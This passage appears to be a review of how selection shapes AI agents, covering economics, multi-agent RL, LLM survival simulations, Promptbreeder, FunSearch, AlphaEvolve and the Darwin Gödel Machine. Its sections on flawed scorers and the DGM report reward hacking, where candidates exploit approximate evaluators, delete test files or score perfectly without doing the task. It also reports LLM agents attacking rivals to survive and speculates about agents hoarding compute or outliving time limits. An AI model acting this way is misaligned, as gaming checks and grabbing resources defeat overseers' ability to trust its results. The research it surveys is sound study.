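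Economists call this the spite effect. *An Illustration of the Essential Difference between Individual and Social Learning* (Vriend, 2000) studies it in a market where a few firms choose how much to produce. For example, suppose two firms have no costs and face a price of 12 minus their total output. If each produces 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16, and neither can earn more by changing only its own output. If one firm raises its output to 6, the price falls to 2. That firm now earns 12 instead of 16, but its rival earns only 8. A firm that learned from its own profits would return to 4 units, whereas a firm that copied the more profitable one would produce 6.

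Vriend used a genetic algorithm in two ways to compare one market directly with and without selection among firms. When the algorithm copied production levels from firm to firm, output rose to the competitive level, where the price only just covers the cost of another unit. When each firm ran a separate algorithm on its own ideas, output settled at the lower level where no firm gains by changing alone. Selection made the firms sell more than was good for them, although their customers benefited. The result for individual learning is less secure, because Arifovic's earlier work had found the competitive outcome under both kinds of learning, as Arifovic and Maschek (2006) note in *Revisiting Individual Evolutionary Learning in the Cobweb Model*.

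### Harvest and Cleanup

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2018), Wang, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind combined selection with reinforcement learning in two games where five agents at a time collect apples worth one point each. In Harvest, apples regrow only near other apples, so a patch never recovers once the group picks it bare. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to remove waste from the water supply, which earns them no points. In both games, an agent can "tag" another, which takes 1 point from the tagger and 50 from the tagged agent.

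The population had 50 agents. Each learned from its apples and fines plus an internal reward, which a small "reward network" computed from the recent earnings of all five players. Only selection and mutation could change the reward network. The Capture the Flag agents also had evolved rewards, but here the internal reward could evolve to rise or fall with what other players earned.

In most versions, PBT copied the agents that scored best individually. In the last version below, all five players in a game used the same reward network, and reward networks evolved separately according to the group's total score.

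| Choice of partners | Reward network | Group's total score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | About 0 in Cleanup, 400 in Harvest |
| Random | One per agent | No better in Cleanup, somewhat better in Harvest |
| Cooperators with cooperators | None | Same as random partners without a reward network |
| Cooperators with cooperators | One per agent | Very high in both |
| Random | Shared by the group | As high as with matched cooperators |

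A group in Harvest scores 400 when everyone picks as fast as possible. Selection on individual scores did little to restrain agents with random partners, because the benefits of one agent's restraint were shared by everyone in the game. Matching cooperators with one another returned more of the benefit to the agents that had held back. The shared reward network worked for a different reason. Its fitness was the group's total score, which did not rise when one player took apples at another's expense. In Cleanup, the evolved network mainly rewarded agents when others got apples.

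These results don't show that selection made the agents greedy. Every version used PBT, including the baseline, so there was no comparison without selection, and self-interested reinforcement learners usually overuse a shared resource anyway. The scoring also gave spiteful agents little advantage under selection. A tagger loses 1 point and its target loses 50, which lowers the average score of the other 49 agents by 50/49, or about 1.02 points, so tagging someone purely to get ahead almost breaks even. In a population of five, that average would fall by 12.5 points, and selection would strongly favour tagging.

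### Crowding without selection

Competition for resources can change behaviour even when no agent leaves more copies than another. Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, borrowed Thomas Malthus's idea that prosperity makes populations grow. They spread several species of agents over a set of simulated islands. All members of a species share one neural network, which learns from all their experience. After each episode, the program shifts each species towards the islands where its members received the most reward, so success on an island leads to crowding there.

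However, the total size of each species never changes. A species that grows on one island must shrink elsewhere, which Leibo and colleagues compare to migration. Every network therefore keeps the same number of copies overall, so the covariance in the Price equation is zero.

Crowding still had a strong effect. In the game Clamity, agents swim as larvae, then settle permanently as clams and earn reward by filtering food. Settling at once is safe, but rich patches of nutrients lie more than ten steps away. Agents trained alone never learned to reach them, and adding a curiosity bonus led to only occasional visits. Agents trained on crowded islands had to spread out, because clams whose shells touch can't feed. They found the patches and still swam to them when tested alone.

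Leibo and colleagues also trained agents in groups fixed at 32, about the size the best islands had reached. These agents found the patches too, but less consistently, and eventually went back to settling at once. Competition at a fixed size therefore accounted for much of the effect, and linking crowding to success added to it. In another game, agents earned more by eating only one type of shrub, and each type grew better when others thinned out its competitors. Four species earned more per head than a single species because they could specialise, so in this game scarcity led the agents to divide the food instead of fighting over it.

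Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Neural MMO*, built a world modelled on massively multiplayer online games. Agents looked for food and water, could attack one another, and earned 1 point for every step they stayed alive. They came from up to eight populations, each with its own network. The program drew each new agent from a randomly chosen population, so foraging better did not give a population more new agents. An agent stopped earning reward when it died, but its population's network continued to learn by gradient descent.

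The team trained populations in worlds with at most 16, 32, 64 or 128 agents and then put them into the same world. The populations trained in more crowded worlds always survived longer. Agents in larger populations also explored more of the map, and separate populations settled in separate areas. Competition thus made the agents better at getting food without any selection among networks. Agents were rewarded for surviving, which made food valuable to them, so the behaviour can also be explained without a drive to acquire resources.

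*Neural MMO v1.3* (2020) kept the core of the game. In *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (2023), agents played in teams and could trade, carry weapons and collect gold, mostly by defeating computer-controlled characters. These additions give agents more to accumulate, but they do not by themselves introduce selection.

### Language models that fight over food

Language models may start with behaviours that other agents have to learn. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language model agents in a world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of agents competing for food. The agents used energy to move and died when it ran out. They could gather more, share it, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The instructions described these actions but gave the agents no goal, yet they reproduced and shared energy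 when food was plentiful.

In a harsher test, two agents began side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food available. The researchers ran the test with and without a sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game.

| Model | Trials with an attack | With the extra sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
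| Five others, including two Claude models | 0% | 0% |

Selection among the agents can't explain the attacks. All the agents in a run used the same model and basic instructions, so parents had no heritable differences to pass on. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models learned ways of reasoning about survival from human text, much as AlphaStar's agents learned habits by imitating human players. That would be a problem for Zador and LeCun's argument, but population methods don't create it.

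Masumori and Ikegami go too far in calling this a genuine survival instinct, because a drive for self-preservation should not disappear so easily when the instructions change. A single sentence nearly eliminated GPT-4o's attacks, and the percentages are consistent with only six trials per condition. In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure on the far side of a lethal poison zone. GPT-4o obeyed in a third of trials, but GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always did.

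Greater scarcity doesn't always lead to more fighting. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) varied how much food 16 Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents needed each turn. When they needed 2 units, they attacked 76 times in one 60-turn run and 85 times in another, or about one attack for every eight actions. When they needed 7, most died within 20 turns, and they made about one attack for every ten actions. Successful trades peaked at 29, when agents needed 5 units.

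Pasichnyk also ran one game in which agents could reproduce, and no agent attacked another. The model was probably responding to a different situation, since the game also used a smaller map and let agents send messages. Selection is an unlikely explanation because the agents had only three offspring in 40 turns, and the offspring inherited scores for traits such as strength and charisma rather than strategies. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a longer-lasting world with scarce energy, limited lifespans and reproduction, where language-model agents developed cooperative norms and a division of labour. Its agents also left written artifacts for later ones to use, so culture could accumulate regardless of which agents reproduced.

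### Selection among strategies

To study selection, researchers have to let agents differ and then copy the more successful ones. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) does this with a giving game. Twelve agents start with 10 units each. In each of 12 rounds, half the agents decide how much to give a partner, who receives double the amount. The partner may have a reputation for generosity or meanness. The richer half then survives, and six new agents write strategies after reading those of the survivors. The process lasts ten generations.

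The outcome depended on the model. In each model's best run, donations grew by an average of 4.35% per generation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.23% with Gemini 1.5 Flash, but fell by 1.65% with GPT-4o. Even Claude's agents became cooperative in only three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away 50% to 54% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two.

The same survival rule therefore led to generosity in some populations and hoarding in others, and it is unclear how much of either was due to selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The change could come from how each model rewrites a strategy, regardless of which agents survive. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge this possibility, but they did not run a comparison with randomly chosen survivors. They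 also instructed the agents to maximise their own resources and told them that the best half would survive, so an agent could decide to hoard even without selection.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, come closer to isolating the effect of selection because they varied its strength. They asked three language models to write game strategies as code, instructing them to be either "Selfish" or "Collective". In one game, n players harvest a shared resource for 20 rounds. A restrained player takes 1/(2n) of the stock each round, and an intensive one takes 1/n. If everyone harvests intensively in the same round, the resource is permanently depleted.

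The simulation had 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. After each generation, a user i compares results with a random other user j and copies j's choices with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(π_j − π_i)))

Here π is a user's total payoff, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and β is the strength of selection. When β is zero, users copy one another half the time whatever their payoffs, and the population drifts. If j is ahead by 0.1, the probability is 52% at β = 1 and 60% at β = 4. Users also occasionally switch model or attitude at random. After 2,000 generations the results for the shared resource were:

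| Selection strength β | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% | 83% | 36% | 24% |
| 1 | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |
| 4 | 12% | 94% | 6% | 8% |

Welfare is the group's total harvest, scaled from the worst possible result to the best. Under pure drift, Collective users should average 50%, because random switching favours neither attitude. In groups of 64, stronger selection left fewer Collective users and a more depleted resource. This is the best evidence among the language-model studies that selection can make agents take more. At β = 1, Selfish users also dominated large groups in the team's other two games.

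In groups of four, weak selection slightly favoured Collective users, since a small group can consist entirely of them by chance and do very well. Strong selection nearly eliminated them, yet welfare rose to 94%. Most users had switched to Gemini's Selfish strategies, which preserve the resource well in small groups. Selection had spread the selfish label without spreading destructive behaviour, so an agent's instructions alone don't show how greedy it is.

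In the large groups, selection also started from selfish strategies, because the researchers had asked for them. Intensive harvesting also brings a player more in the current round, so a short-sighted reward learner could well reach the same result. The experiment therefore shows that copying successful strategies can spread overuse, but not that selection produces more overuse than reward learning would.

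### A neutral control

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. The copies differed only in their instructions. Each began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 per answer. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer, and another charged them 1 for each token, or short piece of text, that they generated. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with a new one whose instructions were rewritten from those of one of the five most profitable agents. The study also included a neutral version without money, a comparison that Vallinder and Hughes lacked. In that version, the program replaced two randomly chosen agents each round with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents.

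| Version | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Generating tokens takes computing power, so token counts are a rough measure of an agent's resource use. Usage rose under selection for accuracy, but it also rose in the neutral version, and the final difference between the two was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore doesn't show that selection for accuracy made agents use more. Selection clearly reduced usage when tokens cost money. It also made the agents much less accurate, because agents that wrote less made more mistakes, which that market did not penalise. A tendency to acquire resources could spread as a similar side effect if it accompanied a trait that selection favoured.

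The agents knew nothing about the payment rules and received no feedback, so they couldn't have planned any of this. The experiment has the right control, but it doesn't test competition over a shared resource, because the agents never competed directly for tokens and one agent's use didn't reduce what was available to the others.

Such controls are rare, and none of these studies compared copying by score with copying at random among learning agents in a world with a limited resource. The available evidence suggests that selection spreads taking when taking improves an agent's chances of being copied, and can spread restraint when restraint improves those chances more. Reward learning would often push agents in the same direction. Spite is the main exception, but it requires agents to share an environment with a substantial part of the population they are competing against. The studies also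 didn't check whether agents kept taking a resource after it had become useless to them, which would have tested for a drive to take.

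## Language models as the source of variation: Promptbreeder, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, a language model rewrote profitable agents' instructions for newcomers to use. Several systems apply the same technique to problems in mathematics and engineering. They breed prompts or programs much as a genetic algorithm would, but the mutations come from a language model instead of random noise. If those mutations already reflect knowledge of the problem, selection may account for much less of the final design.

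### The shared loop

1. Store. People supply one or more simple candidates, and an archive keeps them with their scores.
2. Choose. The program picks a parent from the archive, favouring high scorers, and often adds other good candidates as inspiration.
3. Mutate. It puts these into a prompt and asks a language model for an altered version.
4. Score. An automatic evaluator tests the new candidate.
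5. Keep or discard. A candidate that works and scores well enough joins the archive and may become a parent.

The loop meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. The language model normally stays the same throughout, so only the contents of the archive evolve.

### Promptbreeder

*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) evolves task prompts, the instructions that accompany a question and affect how well a model answers it. The population has 50 members, each typically consisting of two task prompts and a mutation prompt, which is an instruction for altering them. In each generation, the program pairs the members at random, scores them on a sample of 100 questions, and replaces the loser of each pair with a mutated copy of the winner.

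The basic mutation is

P′ = LLM(M + P)

where P is a task prompt, M is a mutation prompt, and the plus sign joins the two texts. In one of the team's examples, P is "Solve the math word problem, giving your answer as an arabic numeral", and M asks for the same instruction without any of the original words. A model might reply, to invent an answer, "Calculate what this puzzle asks for and reply in digits". That reply is P′, and it survives if it helps the model answer more questions than its next rival does.

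The mutation prompts evolve as well:

M′ = LLM(H + M)

H asks the model to summarise and improve the instruction that follows, and the program immediately uses the result, M′, to alter a task prompt. M′ has no score of its own, so it spreads only by producing good task prompts and staying attached to them. Fernando and colleagues point out that population-based training selects learning rates in the same indirect way.

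Promptbreeder uses nine mutation operators. One, called Lamarckian, gives the model a correct piece of working and prompts it to infer the instruction that led to it. Another gives the model a list of prompts ordered from worst to best but described as running from best to worst. The false description seemed to make the suggestions more varied, because the model otherwise tended to imitate the last item.

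With Google's PaLM 2 model, the best evolved prompt scored 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. OPRO, another automatic method, scored 80.2%, and a strong hand-designed strategy scored 60.5%. On a test of recognising hate speech, evolution raised accuracy from 80% to 89%. These gains now matter mainly as evidence of how sensitive the models of 2023 were to wording. The winning GSM8K prompt was little more than the word "SOLUTION". It gives no advice about mathematics, so its success probably owed more to the scoring of candidate prompts than to any insight in the model that proposed it.

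### FunSearch and the cap set problem

FunSearch, also from 2023, evolves short programs. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues applied it to cap sets in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. A cap set is a set of points, each a list of n numbers that are 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line. Three different points lie on a line if their numbers add up to a multiple of three in every position, as with (0,0), (0,1) and (0,2). The problem is to find the largest cap set for each n.

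The researchers wrote most of the program, which gives every point a priority, then goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that does not complete a line. FunSearch evolved only the function that sets the priorities, starting from one that gave every point zero.

To produce a new function, FunSearch prompts the model with two existing ones, labelled versions 0 and 1 in order of increasing score, followed by the header of version 2. The model then continues the text by writing version 2. The prompt doesn't include the scores, but the order of the versions suggests the direction of improvement.

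The archive is divided into islands, separate populations that evolve independently. FunSearch periodically deletes every program on the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of a top program from a surviving island. Selection therefore acts among islands as well as within them, and a single early success cannot spread to all the islands at once.

After about a million samples from the model, FunSearch had found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. It matched the best known sizes in dimensions three to seven. It also improved a related bound on how fast cap sets grow. If c_n is the size of the largest cap set in n dimensions, this growth rate is

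C = sup c_n^(1/n)

where "sup" means the smallest number that none of the values exceeds. The 512-point set doesn't help here, since 512^(1/8) is only about 2.18 and the known lower bound was already 2.2180. A separate search for building blocks of larger cap sets raised the bound to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program, noticed a symmetry in it, and limited further searches to symmetric solutions, which brought the bound to 2.2202. This was the largest improvement in 20 years, though still far from the upper bound of 2.756, and part of the credit belongs to the people who saw the pattern.

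### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's next system, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe, gives the language model more to change and more to go on:

| | Promptbreeder | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| What evolves | Task prompts and mutation prompts | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | Whole code files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
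| What the model sees | A parent prompt or a list of prompts, without numerical scores | Two functions in order of score | Several programs with their scores and outputs |
| What the score measures | Correct answers | One quantity | One or several quantities |
| Population | Random pairs | Islands | Islands combined with a grid of different kinds of solution |

AlphaEvolve uses stronger models than FunSearch did and needs only thousands of samples from them. Evaluating programs on several scores often improved results even on the one score the researchers cared about. They suggest that programs that do well on different scores give the model more varied ideas to combine.

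AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes. AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for such methods by gradient descent, rather than evolving the method itself. Over 15 successive mutations, it changed the program's optimiser, loss function and use of random noise. The search improved the record for 14 sizes of matrix.

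Saving one multiplication in 49 matters more when a computer splits a large matrix into blocks and applies the method again inside each block, because the number of multiplications for n-by-n matrices then grows roughly as n^2.79 instead of n^2.81. Mathematicians already had theoretical methods with a much lower exponent. In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered that exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177. About 60% of this tiny gain came from the team's new gradient method, before AlphaEvolve refined it. Later work in 2026 went far beyond both results.

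The data-centre result has had more practical effect. Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns computing jobs to machines. A machine that runs out of memory can't use its spare processors, and the reverse is also true. AlphaEvolve found a short rule for ranking the machines that have room for a job. If the job would take a share c of a machine's free processing capacity and a share m of its free memory, the machine scores

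−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

A machine on which the job would take half the processors and half the memory scores −3. One on which it would take 90% of the processors and 10% of the memory scores about −10.1, so Borg chooses the more balanced match. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the rule had been in use for over a year by May 2025.

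AlphaEvolve also sped up an important part of Gemini's training software by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Gemini models propose AlphaEvolve's mutations, so the system slightly sped up the training of its own source of variation. But Gemini itself was not under selection, because the score applied to the software, not the model.

### Successors and uses in 2026

Open-source versions soon followed, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that another open system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems and, given equal budgets, beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six. Tamulevičius, a Google engineer, has since announced that AlphaEvolve is generally available to the company's cloud customers.

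Many of the uses in 2026 aim to make software and hardware more efficient. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to programs that compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. In *CodeEvolve*, Singh (2026) describes an unrelated system of the same name, which sped up seven heavily used functions in a large company's Java code by an average factor of about 15 and outperformed a single attempt by a language model on five of them. In *EvolVE* (2026), a similar search over chip designs reduced the area of one circuit by 6% without making it slower.

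Some systems also train the model that proposes the changes. Novikov and colleagues cite one by Surina and colleagues that keeps fine-tuning its language model with reinforcement learning during the search. This is trial-and-error learning in a single network, since the system doesn't copy one model over another. Because the model learns from the scores, it can bring the tendencies that scored well to later problems, whereas with a frozen model, anything the search discovers stays in the archive.

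### How far the mutations are directed

A language model's edits tend to be attempts at improvement, unlike biological mutations, which are random in that they arise regardless of whether they would help the organism. The edits also usually leave a program able to run, which partly solves the problem that made Ray doubt whether ordinary machine code could evolve. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, and they contrast its "intelligent, syntactically-aware modifications" with random changes of characters.

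The Price equation can separate the effect of selection from the effect of edits. Suppose an archive holds two programs that score 50 and 70, and both programs in the next generation descend from the better one. Selection raises the average from 60 to 70. If random edits then broke most copies and lowered scores by 30 points on average, the new average would be 40, and the search would have to test many copies to find a rare improvement. If a language model's edits instead added 5 points on average, the new average would be 75, and a third of the 15-point gain would come from the edits.

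These numbers are invented, and the published experiments don't allow a real calculation. Novikov and colleagues tested a version of AlphaEvolve that gave the model the same starting program every time, and it did clearly worse on both problems they tried. This is good evidence that building on earlier results matters, but the test removed inheritance along with selection. Keeping inheritance but picking parents at random would separate their effects. Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral market did roughly that, and accuracy still rose, so repeated rewriting by a language model can produce a good deal of improvement without selection.

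People also direct the variation. In one of Georgiev and colleagues' problems, AlphaEvolve fell well short of the best known construction until the researchers told it that a set of that size was possible, after which it found several. The researchers also report that experts in a subject always got much better results than non-experts.

Selection still needs variety, even when a language model's knowledge guides the changes. Runs that used only the most capable models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in a cheaper one. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the cheaper model's ideas were worse on average but more varied, which gives selection a wider range to choose from.

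Like natural selection, the loop has competing lineages, but much of the design can come from the model's proposals. The lineages are also less separate than those of most animals, because a model given several programs at once can combine ideas from all of them. This is the sort of free exchange that, according to Boudry and Friederich, weakens natural selection.

### Programs that fight for memory

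Most of these systems score candidates on a fixed problem. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) instead had candidates compete against each other in the programming game Core War. Programs called warriors share a circular memory, typically with 8,000 cells that each hold one instruction. Unlike Tierra's programs, warriors can write anywhere in memory, so one can kill a rival by planting an instruction that ends any process that tries to run it.

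Each round evolves a new warrior against the champions of earlier rounds, with GPT-4.1 mini writing and mutating the programs. In a battle of N warriors over T steps, warrior i has fitness

F_i = Σ_t (N/T) · A_i,t / Σ_j A_j,t

where A is 1 while a warrior is alive and 0 afterwards. Two warriors that both survive to the end score 1 each. If one kills the other halfway through, it scores 1.5 and its victim scores 0.5. The designers therefore rewarded killing directly, and evolution did not have to discover that it paid.

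Evolved warriors fought much better than unevolved ones. A warrior that the model wrote without evolution beat 1.7% of 294 human-designed warriors on average, and a set of eight such attempts beat 22.1%. When the team evolved a specialist against each human warrior, the specialists together beat 89.1%. Each specialist went through 1,000 rounds of mutation, however, so the specialists had the advantage of far more computing as well as inheritance.

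A typical specialist beat or tied only 27.9% of the human warriors. Training against a growing list of past champions made the warriors more general, as it did for AlphaStar's main agents. It also reduced rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77% compared with training against only the latest champion. Across 96 separate runs, the warriors gradually became more alike in how they performed against human opponents, though their code remained just as varied. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in different animals.

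The best warriors launched many threads, or parallel processes, and touched relatively few memory addresses. Extra threads make a warrior harder to kill, because a rival has to stop every one, but they don't bring extra processor time, since the machine runs one instruction per warrior at each step. Covering more memory helped mainly among warriors with few threads. The pattern comes from averaging over battles with different opponents, which the team calls only a rough guide. It suggests that selection favoured taking memory only where that helped a warrior survive.

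Reproduction also works differently than in Tierra. Successful warriors have descendants because past champions supply the starting programs for each new round, but the search program alone selects which code to mutate. A warrior that copies itself across memory during a battle only becomes harder to kill, since those copies vanish when the battle ends.

### Flaws in the scorer

Evolutionary search can find mistakes in the evaluator as readily as it finds good solutions. Georgiev and colleagues call this the "cheating phenomenon". In some of their experiments, AlphaEvolve exploited evaluators that checked a condition only approximately or used the unreliable answers of a cheap language model.

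An approximate check can accept an invalid solution. Suppose a solution must be a function that is never negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at every hundredth. The function cos(200πx) passes because it equals 1 at all of those points, but it is negative on half of the interval and reaches −1 halfway between neighbouring points.

This can happen through selection alone. A mutant that scores higher because of a flaw in the evaluation rises to the top of the archive, becomes a parent, and passes the trick to its offspring. Each candidate has its own evaluation, so the benefit goes to its own lineage, whereas in the GenProg case deleting the target files gave every candidate a perfect score. A language model may also find such tricks sooner than random mutation would, because it can propose code that suits the test.

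The most reliable defence is to limit what candidates can change. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found suitable, so even a bad rule can't put a job on a machine without room for it. In the work on Gemini's software, AlphaEvolve could change how a calculation was divided into parts but not the calculation itself. Dupont and colleagues relied on a theorem that any solution meeting their conditions gives a valid bound, and they checked those conditions rigorously.

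Few practical problems come with such a theorem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem in a few hours, but they worked mostly on mathematical problems with a clear numerical goal. The experts' work was a form of selection too, since they kept changing what counted as fit after seeing what the search produced.

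A flawed scorer would be more worrying if the proposing model were also trained. A trick that stays in an archive affects only one problem, but a model rewarded for finding tricks might look for them on other problems too. Experiments by Højmark and colleagues make this plausible. Reinforcement learning made a model follow its grader's supposed preferences more closely, although the experiments did not involve evolutionary search.

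### Can selection favour taking more?

In many of these systems, selection favours solutions that use fewer resources. The work on Gemini's software scored programs on speed, and the chip search penalised area and power. FunSearch favours shorter programs as parents and discards any that exceed its time and memory limits. Under this kind of scoring, a program that used extra resources without improving its results would lose to a leaner one.

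When running time is limited but not penalised, selection should favour programs that use all of it. Georgiev and colleagues usually evolved search programs and gave each a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best solution it could. Stopping early has no benefit, and searching for longer sometimes finds something better. A program could score higher still by starting extra processes, or by leaving one running after its time was up, if the evaluator failed to notice. Acquisitive behaviour could spread this way even though nobody had rewarded it, but none of these studies reports a case.

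A trait that doesn't affect the score can also spread, because selection doesn't remove it and the language model may keep adding it. The answers in Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral market also grew longer, probably because of how the model rewrote instructions. If a model tended to write programs that reserved more memory than they needed, this trait could build up in an archive without any selection for it. Penalizing memory use or preferring economical programs would counteract this.

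None of this would amount to a drive in the programs AlphaEvolve usually produces. A scheduling rule, for example, calculates a number and does not operate in other situations where it could seek anything. Zador and LeCun's objection therefore mostly holds for these cases, although the language model that writes the mutations learned from text by humans, who did evolve, and may pass on some of their habits.

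Evolved prompts are more likely to produce a drive, because they steer a model that can act in many situations. Suppose a system evolved prompts for agents on long tasks, and agents with more money or computing power tended to score higher. Selection might favor a prompt that tells the agent to gather as many resources as possible, and the agent might keep following it after extra resources stopped being useful. The same could happen with coding agents that rewrite themselves, where the program under selection also helps write its successors.

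## Coding agents that rewrite themselves: the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) evolves a population of coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to read, write and run code. Each agent produces offspring by editing a copy of its own code, so an agent that gets better at programming may also get better at producing offspring. In AlphaEvolve, by contrast, a separate language model proposes every change to the evolving programs.

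The name refers to *Goedel Machines*, a 2003 proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are not feasible for practical software. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test. The system makes the change, then measures how well the new agent does on coding tasks.

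### The algorithm

The archive starts with one simple agent, a Python program built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. The agent has a tool for running commands and a crude editor that can only overwrite whole files. The system then creates each new agent in five steps.

1. Choose a parent. The program picks an agent from the archive with probability proportional to

   w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

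   where α is the share of test tasks the agent solved and n is its number of working children.
2. Diagnose. Another language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. Rewrite. The parent carries out the suggestion on a copy of its own code.
4. Test. The child attempts 10 coding tasks. If it does well enough, it goes on to 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the best agents then face another 140.
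5. Store. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The second factor in the formula is a novelty bonus for agents with few children. An agent with no children has a weight of 0.5 if it solves half its tasks and about 0.05 if it solves a fifth of them. The weight of the agent that solves half falls to about 0.05 only once it has nine working children.

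Like AlphaEvolve's loop, this one meets Lewontin's conditions. But the program never removes an agent from the archive, so agents compete to be chosen as parents rather than for space. The novelty bonus also reduces the chance that an agent with many offspring is chosen again, whereas in nature a prolific lineage spreads.

The software around the language model evolves: its tools, its instructions and the order in which it does things. The agents can't change the language models, the benchmarks, the diagnosis step, or the rules for choosing parents and storing children.

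### Results and what produced them

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it was tested on from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in Python software, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the tasks used for selection, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Some drop in the gain is normal when a program picks the best of many agents on a small test, because part of the winner's lead is luck.

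The evolved agents could replace specific text in a file instead of overwriting the whole file. They also made several attempts at a task and had a language model pick the best one. These changes helped other models too, though unevenly. On SWE-bench, the evolved software raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19% to 59.5%. The agent evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini added only about one point when the team switched it to either of two Claude models.

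The team also ran versions with parts removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best scorer as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the version without an archive, each child that could still edit code replaced its parent, regardless of its score. This version kept inheritance and the language model's edits but removed selection by score. The AlphaEvolve experiments had no such comparison. Performance hardly improved, so the edits achieved little without selection. The control is imperfect, because a single bad edit could handicap every later agent.

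When the first agent made all the edits, selection still produced about 60% of the full gain on each benchmark. Self-rewriting seems to account for the rest, although the full DGM also cost about $22,000 to run on SWE-bench, more than twice as much as the version with a fixed editor. Always picking the best-scoring agent as the parent did about as badly as fixing the editor. The best SWE-bench agent's lineage included two drops in score, so a rule that always favoured the current leader might have abandoned it.

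In a side experiment with a different goal, one agent got a perfect score without doing the intended task. The team concluded that optimising a numerical measure often has undesirable results, in line with Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### Better agents that cost more to run

Zhang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the higher-scoring agents also used more computing than the first agent, though some agents that used a lot of computing did worse than others that used less. As with AlphaEvolve's search programs, each run had a time limit but no penalty for using more computing within it, and making several attempts at a task raises the chance that one of them is good.

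Making several attempts at a task is a mild form of acquisitive behaviour that nobody rewarded directly. It is probably a means to a higher score rather than a drive. Selection may not be the main cause, since a language model could suggest this well-known technique anyway. Testing for a drive would require tasks where a second attempt is useless.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The DGM relies on the assumption that an agent that codes well will also produce good offspring. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. In completed family trees, they compared the measure used to choose parents with the best score among each agent's descendants. For the DGM, the correlation was only 0.29 on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot, so agents that coded well often had mediocre descendants.

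Their alternative, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), judges an agent by its clade, the biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. The quantity they would like to know is

CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′) over all a′ in the clade of a ]

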